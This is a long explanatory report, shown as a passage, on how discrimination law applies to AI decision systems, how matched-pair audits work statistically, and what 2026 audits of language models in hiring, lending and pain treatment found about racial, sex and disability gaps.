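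Courts disagree on how closely a proxy must match the protected attribute. UK judges require that everyone the criterion disadvantages belong to the protected group. In *James*, for example, only men lost out under the swimming-pool rule. The EU's Court of Justice is less strict, and said in *WABE* that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical symbols could be direct discrimination, even though it also affects people who wear large political symbols. Neither approach clearly covers first names. Names would fail the UK test because some white Americans have names that most people associate with Black Americans. The EU court might not accept them either, since it has refused to treat country of birth as equivalent to ethnic origin.

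Features can reveal more in combination than any one of them does alone. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, a boys' school starts admitting girls. Attendance alone then no longer reveals an applicant's sex, but attendance together with an age above a certain limit does. A neural network combines its inputs in far more complicated ways, and an auditor who checked only one input at a time could miss such a proxy.

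Averages can also hide a proxy. Weerts and colleagues measured the association between sex and family relationship in a set of US census records, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). Almost everyone listed as a husband was male and almost everyone listed as a wife was female, but the other categories lowered the overall score to 0.271.

### The case for judging results

Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues that regulators should stop trying to make lending fair by controlling what goes into an algorithm. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), she built a hypothetical lender to test the usual approaches. She combined real mortgage applications from a Boston Federal Reserve dataset with simulated defaults, and had a machine-learning algorithm predict each borrower's risk of default. The lender then set prices based on those predictions.

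Gillis argues that removing race from the inputs is ineffective because other inputs can stand in for it, and that doing so can even widen disparities. Suppose a thin credit history signals risk among white borrowers but not among Black borrowers, who more often have one because banks have excluded them. An algorithm that doesn't use race will penalise both groups for it. Removing every proxy is difficult because almost any borrower characteristic carries some information about race. Limiting the algorithm to a short list of approved inputs would make predictions less accurate and could exclude people from credit whom newer kinds of data would help.

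Gillis proposes that regulators test the prices an algorithm produces by comparing borrowers in similar financial positions and checking whether a new algorithm increases or reduces disparities. She extends this to disparate treatment, which courts have traditionally assessed without looking at unequal results. She offered the framework to agencies such as the CFPB, which is less likely to adopt it since it changed its position on disparate impact.

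In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) also favour measuring unjustified disparities. Their method would flag a hiring process that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended this or considered group membership. This avoids having to find a purpose in software, but somebody still has to decide which qualifications justify a difference.

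Julian Nyarko, who studies bias in language models at Stanford, gives a practical reason for testing outputs. In the Stanford interview, he says that bias in these systems can come from the training data, the fine-tuning, the context of use or a combination, so it is hard to determine who intended what. Auditors who cannot inspect every layer of a system can at least test its outputs under controlled conditions. Banks expects disparate impact to become more important in law as AI makes intent and formal classification less useful.

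Nyarko's argument is strongest for closed commercial models and doesn't rule out looking inside a model when an auditor has the weights. Banks's argument depends on the premise that AI systems rarely classify people by race, which is partly an empirical claim about what happens inside them. A model may have learned to distinguish racial groups without a programmer writing a rule for it.

The usual reply to Gillis is that results alone cannot show why a group fares worse. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) describes how the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study in 1973 and 34% of the women. The rates were roughly equal within departments, and the overall gap arose because men and women had applied to different ones. In Europe, the reason for a disparity can also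 determine whether a defendant may justify it, as it did in the Bulgarian case about electricity meters. Weerts and colleagues think comparing group rates is not enough to identify the kind of direct discrimination they study.

The reply is right about raw selection rates, but it does not prove that auditors must examine activations. A breakdown by department was enough to explain the gap at Berkeley, without examining how admissions staff reasoned. Auditors can also test matched pairs without access to the model's internals. Internal evidence would be most useful when an auditor cannot isolate the signal of race in the input, perhaps because it is scattered through a long personal statement.

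Courts have had little experience with evidence about a model's internal workings. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin defendant challenged the use of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Binkyte and colleagues report that reverse engineering COMPAS was hardly possible, so the court relied on general expert assessments of how well the program worked.

Courts can learn more when a company's rules are easier to read. *Counterfactual fairness*, a case study of a food-delivery platform, describes a trial in Italy over an algorithm that ranked riders by reliability. The platform adjusted riders' scores when they missed work because of an accident on the job or a fault in its own system, but not when they missed it for certain other reasons. The court concluded that ignoring those other reasons was a deliberate choice, not a technical limitation. The ruling concerned a scoring rule, though,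 not the representations inside a neural network.

### How the cases apply to the four kinds of difference

An encoded difference is very unlikely to be unlawful on its own. Human interviewers can usually tell an applicant's race and sex, and US discrimination statutes do not treat noticing them as a violation. The provision behind *Teal* covers only classifications that deprive or tend to deprive people of opportunities, though a claimant might argue that a model "classifies" applicants when it represents them by race. The closest factual parallel is TransUnion's unsent files, and the 6,332 consumers had a stronger complaint because the information about them was false and damaging.

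A difference produced by steering a model adds little to a legal claim. The but-for test in *Bostock* changes the applicant's sex and keeps the decision-maker the same. Steering changes the decision-maker, and Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment changed Gemma more than any real application would. But if an outcome audit had already found a racial gap, steering could be useful supporting evidence, because it might help show that the model's representation of race was producing the gap.

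Triggerable differences are harder to classify, because the phrase "tend to deprive" in Title VII might cover them. Suppose an employer's staff rewrite the instructions for a screening model every few weeks, and ordinary wording sometimes makes it reject more Black applicants. A claimant could call the model a continuing barrier, as in *Jacksonville*. The employer would reply that Jacksonville's contractors already faced unequal rules, while its own applicants face only the possibility of unequal treatment. *TransUnion* makes damages for that possibility unlikely. A federal court might order the employer to fix the model, but only if the harm were likely and imminent. These arguments all rest on analogy. Once someone uses the bad wording to screen real applicants, the difference is operative and the ordinary rules apply.

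If an operative difference changes decisions, the claimant can show harm. The open question in the US is whether anyone had the necessary purpose. Equal approval rates are not a complete defence, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that fairness to a group does not excuse discrimination against its members. Gemma's approval rates were nearly equal, but in 22 pairs only one applicant was approved. Had those applicants been real, gains by others of their race would not have excused the rejections. The rejected applicants would still have had to prove that race made the difference, and not some quirk of the particular name, since swapping one white-associated name for another might also have changed a few decisions.

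Sometimes race changes a score without changing the decision. A job applicant could then sue under Title VII's motivating-factor rule, but she could win at most a court order and legal fees. She would also have to persuade the court that a computation can be a "motivating" factor even though no person was motivated by race. *Comcast* and *Lesage* would block most claims for damages outside Title VII.

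A small change can still matter if it affects the terms of the deal. Cook and Kazinnik found racial gaps in interest rates of 5 to 32 basis points, which come to about $150 to $960 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. If courts applied *Muldrow* to lending, which they don't have to do, either amount would probably count as "some harm".

### Is it lawful to delete race from inside a model?

A developer who finds a racial difference in a model's activations may want to remove it. One method uses a concept direction, here a direction in activation space along which race varies, and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it. If *h* is the activation and *r* is the direction, scaled to a length of one, the edited activation is *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*. The model applies the same formula to every applicant.

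There is a good argument that this edit is not unequal treatment. It resembles covering the names on job applications, which employers do to prevent discrimination, and it gives nobody extra points. The developer can also make it before anyone applies, so it is closer to designing a fair test, which *Ricci* allows, than to throwing out the results.

The opposing argument is that the developer finds the direction by sorting examples by race and edits the model for a racial reason. Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by race also covers employers who "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests, and an applicant who would have been hired before the edit could argue that the edit did this. If the edit changes no decisions, nobody has much of a complaint, but there was also little practical reason to make it. If it does change decisions, some applicants will be worse off, and their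 best chance of winning would be the broad reading of *Ricci* and the Harvard admissions case.

The comparison with covering names is more persuasive if the edit removes only the influence of race. The legal risk would grow if the developer kept adjusting the model until approval rates matched, because she would be aiming at a racial result. It would be greatest if she steered Black and white applicants' activations in different directions, which comes close to the separate scoring that Congress banned in 1991. Running such an experiment on a test copy is different because the results aren't used to make decisions about real applicants.

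By contrast, Kelly-Lyth argues that an EU employer relying on a biased algorithm has to use the least discriminatory option reasonably available, which arguably includes making reasonable efforts to remove the bias. But Gillis's objection to leaving race out of the inputs also applies to removing it from the activations. The edited model may rely on other proxies, or apply to everyone a pattern that holds for only one group. A developer who deletes a race direction would therefore need to compare the model's decisions before and after the edit.

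## How does a matched-pair audit work, and what does it prove?

A matched-pair audit compares the decisions made on two cases that differ only in the signal of a protected attribute. Social scientists developed the method to test landlords and employers. Researchers now also use it on language models, where an extra pair costs almost nothing to run, but most of the arguments about what it proves predate these models.

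### From testers to résumés

Social scientists have run audit studies since the 1950s, often to detect racial and sex discrimination that is hard to observe directly, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024). In many of these studies, people pose as applicants. In March 1978, Sylvia Coleman and Kent Willis, testers for a local fair housing group, each asked three times about apartments in two complexes outside Richmond, Virginia. Each time, Coleman, who was Black, heard that nothing was available, and Willis, who was white, heard that there were vacancies.

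In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), which Justia publishes in full, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a tester in Coleman's position has standing to sue. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, so a lie injures a tester even if she expects it and has no intention of renting. Willis had no such claim, because he had heard the truth. (Coleman won the principle but not the money, since she had missed the deadline for her claim as a tester.)

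The decision depends on the wording of the housing statute, and the legal position of employment testers is less clear. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) says that US courts let organisations sue over discrimination their audits uncover. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) calls the question unresolved, though both papers cite the same 1996 EEOC document.

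Researchers who audited employers in person matched their testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and trained them for several days to interview alike. Minority testers generally did worse. But two people are never identical, and these testers knew the purpose of the study. In one project, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expected rejection might have interviewed badly. Testers were also expensive, so a study could use only a few pairs, and one poorly matched pair could skew the result.

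Written applications avoid these problems, and researchers in the UK had been using them since about 1970. The best-known American study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). The two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Most advertisements got two strong résumés and two weaker ones. One strong and one weaker résumé, chosen at random, had names common among Black Americans and rare among white Americans. The economists had chosen the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked them with a survey in Chicago. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as Black names, although they are statistically distinctive.

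Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-associated names and 6.45% of those with Black-associated names. A white-associated name increased the callback rate as much as about eight extra years of experience did. The gap was about the same at companies that advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers.

That experiment measured discrimination across a job market, but it sent too few résumés to each company to identify which ones discriminated. Kline and his co-authors chose 108 large companies, mostly from the Fortune 500, and applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, all in different counties. They planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, spread over several days. They sent 83,643 applications in total. Within 30 days, employers responded to 25.1% of those with white-associated names and 23.0% of those with Black-associated names.

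The gap varied widely between companies. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The economists used a statistical threshold that identified 23 companies as discriminating, with about one of them expected to be a false alarm. Those 23 accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. The estimates suggest that most companies discriminated mildly, so the 23 were not the only ones. The gap depended little on which outside vendor ran a company's hiring website, so screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between companies.

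This concentration is relevant to an objection Heckman raised in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), that audits survey the average firm, while the marginal firm determines how much discrimination affects the market. If only a few employers discriminate heavily, Black workers can in principle work elsewhere. But they would need to know which employers to avoid, and an applicant who gets no reply usually doesn't learn why.

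### The arithmetic

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of loan applications to a lender. Each pair has one white-associated name and one Black-associated name.

| | Black-associated name approved | Black-associated name denied |
|---|---|---|
| **White-associated name approved** | 460 | 40 |
| **White-associated name denied** | 20 | 480 |

The estimated effect of the name is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs, *b* is the number in which only the first applicant succeeds, and *c* is the number in which only the second succeeds. Here that is (40 − 20)/1,000, or 2 percentage points.

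McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain the gap. It ignores the 940 pairs with matching decisions because they favour neither name. If the names made no difference, each of the other 60 pairs would be equally likely to favour either applicant. The test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 400/60, or about 6.7, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs favouring each applicant. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

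An auditor who ignored the pairing would compare 500 approvals out of 1,000 with 480 out of 1,000. The usual test for two separate samples gives a chi-squared statistic of 0.8 (p ≈ 0.37), which is far from significant. That test treats differences in applicants' income and credit history as noise, whereas the two applicants in a matched pair have the same finances. Without pairs, the auditor would need about 8,300 applications from each group to be as confident of a 2-point gap as with the paired test. The impact ratio is 480/500, or 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths rule.

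Real audits can produce the same disagreement. The 108 companies had an overall impact ratio of 0.92, which also passes, but the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was less than one in 10³². The newspaper résumés had a ratio of 0.67, which fails.

Counts of equal treatment can understate discrimination. Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study treated the two races equally in 88% of advertisements, but that figure includes the 83% of advertisements for which they called nobody. When employers treated the races differently, they favoured the white-associated names in 111 cases and the Black-associated names in 46.

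The signal can matter even when the average gap is zero. Kline and colleagues found no significant average difference between the treatment of men and women, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. In Gemma's mortgage decisions, 12 pairs favoured the white-associated name and 10 favoured the other. McNemar's statistic is 0.18, so there is no evidence of an average effect. The model might still be reacting to race in both directions, or just to quirks of individual names. An auditor could check by submitting extra pairs with two names from the *same* group. If those pairs get different decisions just as often, race is probably not the reason.

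The test also doesn't identify individual victims. In the example above, nobody can tell which of the 40 Black applicants were denied a loan because of the name and which were denied because a lender's decisions were inconsistent.

Kline and colleagues think an employer violates Title VII if its decision depends on an applicant's perceived race, whatever its motive, but they doubt that audit statistics alone would always win a case. They expect the statistics to be more useful for deciding which employers to investigate.

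### Can identical files produce a false result?

Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even a perfectly matched audit can find discrimination where none exists, or hide it where it does, because the qualities that a résumé leaves out may vary more in one group than in the other. Suppose an employer calls an applicant if *x* + *u* exceeds a standard *c*, where *x* is the quality visible on the résumé and *u* is everything else that affects productivity. Suppose *u* has the same average in both groups but varies more among white applicants. If the auditor's résumés are weak, an applicant needs an unusually high *u* to exceed the standard, and more white applicants have one. An employer who knows this will call more white applicants, even without disliking Black applicants or believing that they are worse on average.

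If *u* follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the callback rate is Φ((*x* − *c*)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. In this model, a standard deviation only 14% smaller among Black applicants would generate the whole gap between 9.65% and 6.45%. Which group gets more callbacks also depends on the résumés. If they were as far above the standard as these were below it, the same employers would call 90.35% of the white applicants and 93.55% of the Black ones.

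Neumark's correction uses differences in qualifications. The more *u* varies within a group, the less a given improvement in *x* raises that group's callback rate. If employers value a credential equally whoever holds it, the auditor can calculate the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations of *u* by comparing how strongly their callbacks respond to credentials. The auditor can then use that ratio to estimate the remaining penalty for race.

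A rough version of this calculation suggests that the critique does not explain away Bertrand and Mullainathan's result. Moving from the weaker half of their résumés to the stronger half raised callbacks from 7.18% to 13.60% for white-associated names, but only from 5.37% to 8.60% for Black-associated ones. In the model, this implies that *u* varies more among Black applicants. With résumés as weak as these, that would have helped Black applicants, so the raw gap would understate the discrimination. The estimate is imprecise, and it assumes that employers value the same credentials equally for both groups. Employers may instead have given Black applicants less credit for the same achievements, in which case the correction would count a form of discrimination as a difference in variance.

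Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten studies with suitable data. Evidence of discrimination remained in all four housing studies. In the six labour market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance only because the correction has to estimate more quantities from the same data. But the results are a good reason not to treat the size of a callback gap as a fixed property of the labour market.

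The critique matters less to an auditor who only wants to know whether the name changed the decision. The employer still treated two equivalent files differently because of an assumption about a group, even if that assumption was about the group's variability rather than its average. US law does not let employers reject people based on racial generalisations. The critique also implies that the gap may differ, or even reverse, between stronger and weaker applicants, so an audit should include both.

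### What does a name signal?

Employers might be reacting to the social class a name suggests rather than to race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how Black a name sounds. To test the class explanation, they looked up the average education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found that it had little relationship with callbacks. An address in a better neighbourhood also helped applicants with Black-associated names no more than those with white-associated names. If employers were inferring poverty from the name, it should have helped the applicants with Black-associated names more.

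Kline and colleagues sent many more applications and found no significant differences in contact rates between first names within the same race and sex. If class explained the results, the names most associated with lower-class backgrounds should have done noticeably worse. Neither test rules out a small class effect. Using names can also make an audit understate discrimination, because some employers won't notice them. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by stating the applicant's race, as in the test of GPT-4 Turbo described earlier, but few real applications state it.

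In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that matched-pair audits rest on a mistaken idea of race as something researchers could switch while leaving the rest of a person unchanged. She sees race as a social category that gets its meaning partly from people's neighbourhoods, schooling and treatment by others. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), she and the philosopher Lily Hu make a similar argument about sex. If certain features are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, nobody can change an applicant's sex and hold all of those features fixed. Deciding which ones to hold fixed is then partly a moral judgement about what counts as discrimination.

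The usual reply to the claim that the experiment is incoherent is that an auditor switches only the *signal*, such as the name at the top of a résumé. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as manipulating employers' perceptions. This is a good answer, but it narrows the conclusion to how employers respond to a name on a particular kind of résumé. If every applicant in the audit has a degree from the same college and an address in the same suburb, the result may not generalize to Black applicants with different histories. The choice of what to match also determines what an auditor can detect. An auditor who matches pairs on college, for example, can't detect an employer who marks down graduates of historically Black colleges.

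### When equal treatment is not enough

Matched pairs are poor at detecting disparate impact. Suppose an auditor had sent matched pairs of Black and white applicants to Duke Power after it stopped openly segregating its workforce. Both applicants in a pair would have had the same education, so the company's high school diploma rule would have treated them alike. The audit might have found no gap, even though the rule excluded a larger share of Black men than of white men. To find that disparity, the auditor would need data on real applicants, or at least on the population they come from.

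An employer can also discriminate at a stage the audit doesn't reach. Audits by letter usually end with the invitation to an interview, and they miss jobs people get through friends and relatives.

A system may treat identical files identically and still predict the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. As Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, the algorithm predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for help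 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Changing the race on a patient's record would probably not have exposed this. Two records with the same spending history should get the same cost prediction, which might be accurate for both. The researchers found the problem by comparing scores with how ill the patients were. That comparison requires a measure of need that doesn't come from spending, but not access to the model's activations.

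One response to unequal results is to equalise them. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, tested this on data from an earlier audit of age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to American employers. Although the résumés were comparable, employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. The team trained models to imitate these decisions. For one version, they first deleted rejected older applicants at random from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate.

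They judged the models by their false positives, the applicants a model selected who, according to the data, should not have been called. With the employers' decisions taken as correct, one model's false positive rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants, as though the fix had gone too far. They then corrected the data by estimating which decisions had depended on age and reversing enough of them to equalise the callback rates. Measured against the corrected data, the same model's rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. For a neural network, the gap was 9.5 points. The deletions had balanced the totals, but the models still learned to favour younger people from the remaining examples.

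Correcting the training data as well cut the first model's gap to 1.7 points but slightly reduced its accuracy. The correction was possible because the researchers had written comparable résumés for every age group, so they knew that a fair employer would call each group at the same rate.

Groups in real applicant pools may not be equally qualified. *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025), a short account of the same project, reports that popular methods for equalising outcomes began to create discrimination when the researchers altered the data to make one group better qualified. A method that forces equal selection rates on unequally qualified groups has to reject some of the better candidates in the stronger group. Sariola does not say how large the effect was.

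The longer paper gives figures for a related experiment, in which the team made Spanish, a skill that employers rewarded, much more common among younger applicants. At the extreme, 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke it. The neural network trained on equalised data favoured older applicants by 11 points when judged by the employers' decisions, but favoured younger ones by 27 points when judged by the corrected answers. The second figure is hard to interpret because the correction still assumed that both age groups deserved the same callback rate, which would be wrong if the jobs really needed Spanish speakers.

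## What do outcome audits of language models find, and what do they miss?

Outcome audits from 2026 mostly find small gaps between groups in current language models. Where they find a racial gap, it usually favours Black applicants or patients, whereas human employers in the résumé experiments favoured white applicants. Disabled applicants still tend to do worse. Two audits found no gap that remained after statistical correction across the whole study, a result that needs careful interpretation.

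### Which groups do the models favour?

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 American occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex and race, and whether the candidate reported a disability. Each model had to choose between two résumés 70,800 times. The two candidates always had different qualifications, so these were not matched pairs. The researchers used a regression to separate the weight a model gave to identity from the weight it gave to education, experience and skills.

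Twenty of the models had gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to follow instructions and human preferences. These models' odds of selecting a candidate were 13% higher for women than for otherwise identical men, 8% higher for Black candidates than for white ones, and 6% lower for disabled candidates than for non-disabled ones. When two candidates differ only in sex, the models would therefore choose the woman only about 53 times in 100. That gives an impact ratio of 0.89 for men, which passes the four-fifths rule. In earlier experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer.

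The researchers also compared ten post-trained models with their versions from before post-training. After post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large, and the disability penalty was two and a half times as large. However, the earlier versions chose almost at random, and post-training also made the models three to five times as responsive to qualifications. By the study's coefficients, being a woman was worth about 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and 1.3 years after it. The disability penalty fell on this measure, from about 1.6 years to 0.9. Post-training made identity change more decisions, but mainly because it made the models more sensitive to everything on the résumé.

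Wang and colleagues studied where these effects arise in Olmo 3, an open model whose training data are public. They changed one candidate's label, for example to disabled, and measured at each layer how far the resulting difference in activations pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. Post-training changed little in the early layers. By the final layer, it had shifted the effect of being female or Black towards selection (by 0.267 and 0.440 on the study's scale) and the effect of being disabled slightly away from it (by 0.083). At the final layer, this measure is close to the change in the output, so it mostly reproduces a gap that the outcome audit had already found.

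The training data may be a better clue to the cause. Olmo 3's post-training data had 34% fewer safety examples advocating equality for disabled people than advocating gender equality, and 40% fewer than advocating racial equality. The researchers did not test this explanation by retraining the model on more balanced examples, so it remains a hypothesis.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real job postings, using 24,024 matched pairs per model and signalling race only through names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.12 percentage points. It called back only the applicant with the white-associated name in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in 443. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-associated names. Nine favoured Black-associated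 names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

### Two audits that found almost nothing

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for charitable aid. When the models rated requests one at a time, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than white ones. If that pattern were general, an auditor could find bias in either direction by choosing the format. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether it is in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.

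Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles for each task from a public set and gave each profile 40 different names. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, handled 40,726 requests in total. Depending on the request, a model gave a score from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons across four groups, three tasks and three formats. Chance alone would produce about two "significant" results at the usual 5% threshold, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. No comparison was significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear.

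A study can find no disparity because none exists or because the study is too weak to detect one. To tell these apart, the researchers added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It recovered 96% of the largest gap and 76% of the next largest. It could not reliably distinguish the two smallest gaps from zero, and those were closer in size to the effects Lukk had reported.

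Equivalence tests gave stronger evidence. Researchers use them to check whether the data rule out a gap as large as a margin chosen beforehand, whereas an ordinary test only checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results as their margins. For hiring scores, the data ruled out a racial gap larger than 0.084 points, just inside the 0.090 margin. For hiring rankings, the first sample was too small, so they collected additional rankings, four times the original number. The combined data ruled out a gap above 0.052 positions, against a margin of 0.067. They decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate, which weakens the result a little. In lending and triage, the ranking data were insufficient to determine whether a gap of Lukk's size existed.

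The order of the applicants seemed to matter at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white-associated name first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

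Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, reached a similar result in medicine, where clinicians have long undertreated Black patients' pain. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, on 50 cases written by a clinician and six they wrote themselves. Each case identified the patient as a Black, white, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, either explicitly or through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

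The evidence was much more precise for pain scores than for opioid offers. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain scores were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For the decision to offer an opioid, covering every comparison required a margin of 16.3 percentage points, and a hospital could reasonably worry about a much smaller gap.

The choice of model made a far larger difference. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Even two copies of Gemma 3 with the same weights, one compressed to run locally and one hosted online, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended it.

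### Why do the verdicts differ?

| Audit | How it signalled identity | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stated | Choose one of two résumés | Women +13%, Black candidates +8%, disabled candidates −6% |
| Gao and colleagues | Names | Yes or no for one applicant | One model favoured white-associated names, nine favoured Black-associated names, four showed no clear gap |
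| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names | Score, yes or no, or ranking with ties allowed | 0 of 36 comparisons survived correction |
| Young and Matthews | Stated or names | Pain score and opioid decision | 0 of 1,386 comparisons survived correction |

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. In hiring, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested scored Black-associated names 0.047 points higher. This difference was not statistically significant after correction, but it was in the same direction as the gaps in the first two audits. In the pain study, 15 of 17 configurations gave Black patients higher pain scores than white patients when the case stated their race. The typical difference was a few hundredths of a point.

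Pooling results across models can also hide a gap in one of them. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, favoured Black-associated names by 1.04 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit included the same model, but its main results are averages across five models. If only one of the five has a one-point gap, the average moves by 0.2 points.

Stating a patient's race may have a larger effect than implying it with a name. Young and Matthews also applied a looser correction for multiple comparisons within each model, and six differences remained significant. In all six, the patient's race was stated and the model favoured Black patients. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised Black men's pain scores by 0.14 points when given only a name and by 0.15 when race was stated, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Stating race also doesn't always help Black applicants. In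 the test by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving fewer of their mortgage applications.

The answer format matters because some formats cannot show a slight preference. A model that scores applicants from 1 to 5 can give two similar people the same score, but a model that must choose between them has to rank one higher. Wang and colleagues forced a choice. Vohra and Ravikiran, who allowed ties, suggest that forcing a strict order may explain part of the reversal Lukk found.

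Audits with short, neutral prompts may also miss a bias that ordinary documents bring out. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of job advertisements for six small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" sharply lowered the scores of candidates described as Black, Asian or Hispanic, and competitive, dominant language lowered women's scores. The advertisements were synthetic, and larger models might not react as strongly. Other work has found that bias can reappear when a prompt includes realistic company details, even if the prompt also tells the model to be fair.

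The age of the model is probably part of the explanation too. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods first reversed the bias against Black applicants and then reduced the reversal. OpenAI's models fit that account. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white-associated names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black-associated ones by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap. But Gao and colleagues' evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. The task also matters, because open models that Cook and Kazinnik tested in mid-2024 still quoted Black borrowers higher interest rates.

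Some reported disparities are noise. *Instability Floors* (2026) describes an audit of AI agents that make clinical decisions, in which the main model's action differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs of an identical prompt. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution over controlled drugs (17.9%). If 8% of such a model's decisions differ when a patient's race is changed, noise alone could explain the difference.

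An audit that compares group differences with random noise has to measure both over the same number of values. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error of this kind in its own earlier draft, which compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The draft interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so a ratio close to that would be expected even if every group got the same treatment.

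A single name can also distort a result. In the pain study, Gemma 3 seemed to give every other group higher pain scores than white men. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group, and almost all of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got ordinary scores. If they had used only Greg Baker for white men, they might have reported a bias in favour of minority patients.

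### What does a null result show?

A null result supports a claim about the average effect of one signal in one model with one prompt. The smaller the gap the audit could rule out, the stronger that claim is. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models on yes-or-no hiring decisions. The models called back about 56% of applicants, and the confidence interval for the racial gap ran from −0.5 to +0.2 percentage points, so the impact ratio across the five models was very close to 1. An auditor could report that with some confidence, and it is much more informative than "we found no significant bias".

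The study did not vary disability, so its data cannot show how disability affects the model's decisions. Its averages, like any from matched applications, also cannot rule out preferences that cancel each other out, or show that real applicants of different races would succeed at equal rates. A bank that later edits its prompt or switches models would need a new audit.

Sometimes the design of a test keeps bias from appearing. In a pilot for the pain study, each case included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the others copied it in 61% and 83% of their answers. The pilot found almost no differences between groups because the models were hardly assessing pain. Young and Matthews then removed the ratings and described the patients' behaviour instead. A similar problem arises when models nearly always make the same decision. Nine of the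 17 configurations they ran on the clinician's cases offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could not have been offered one much more often.

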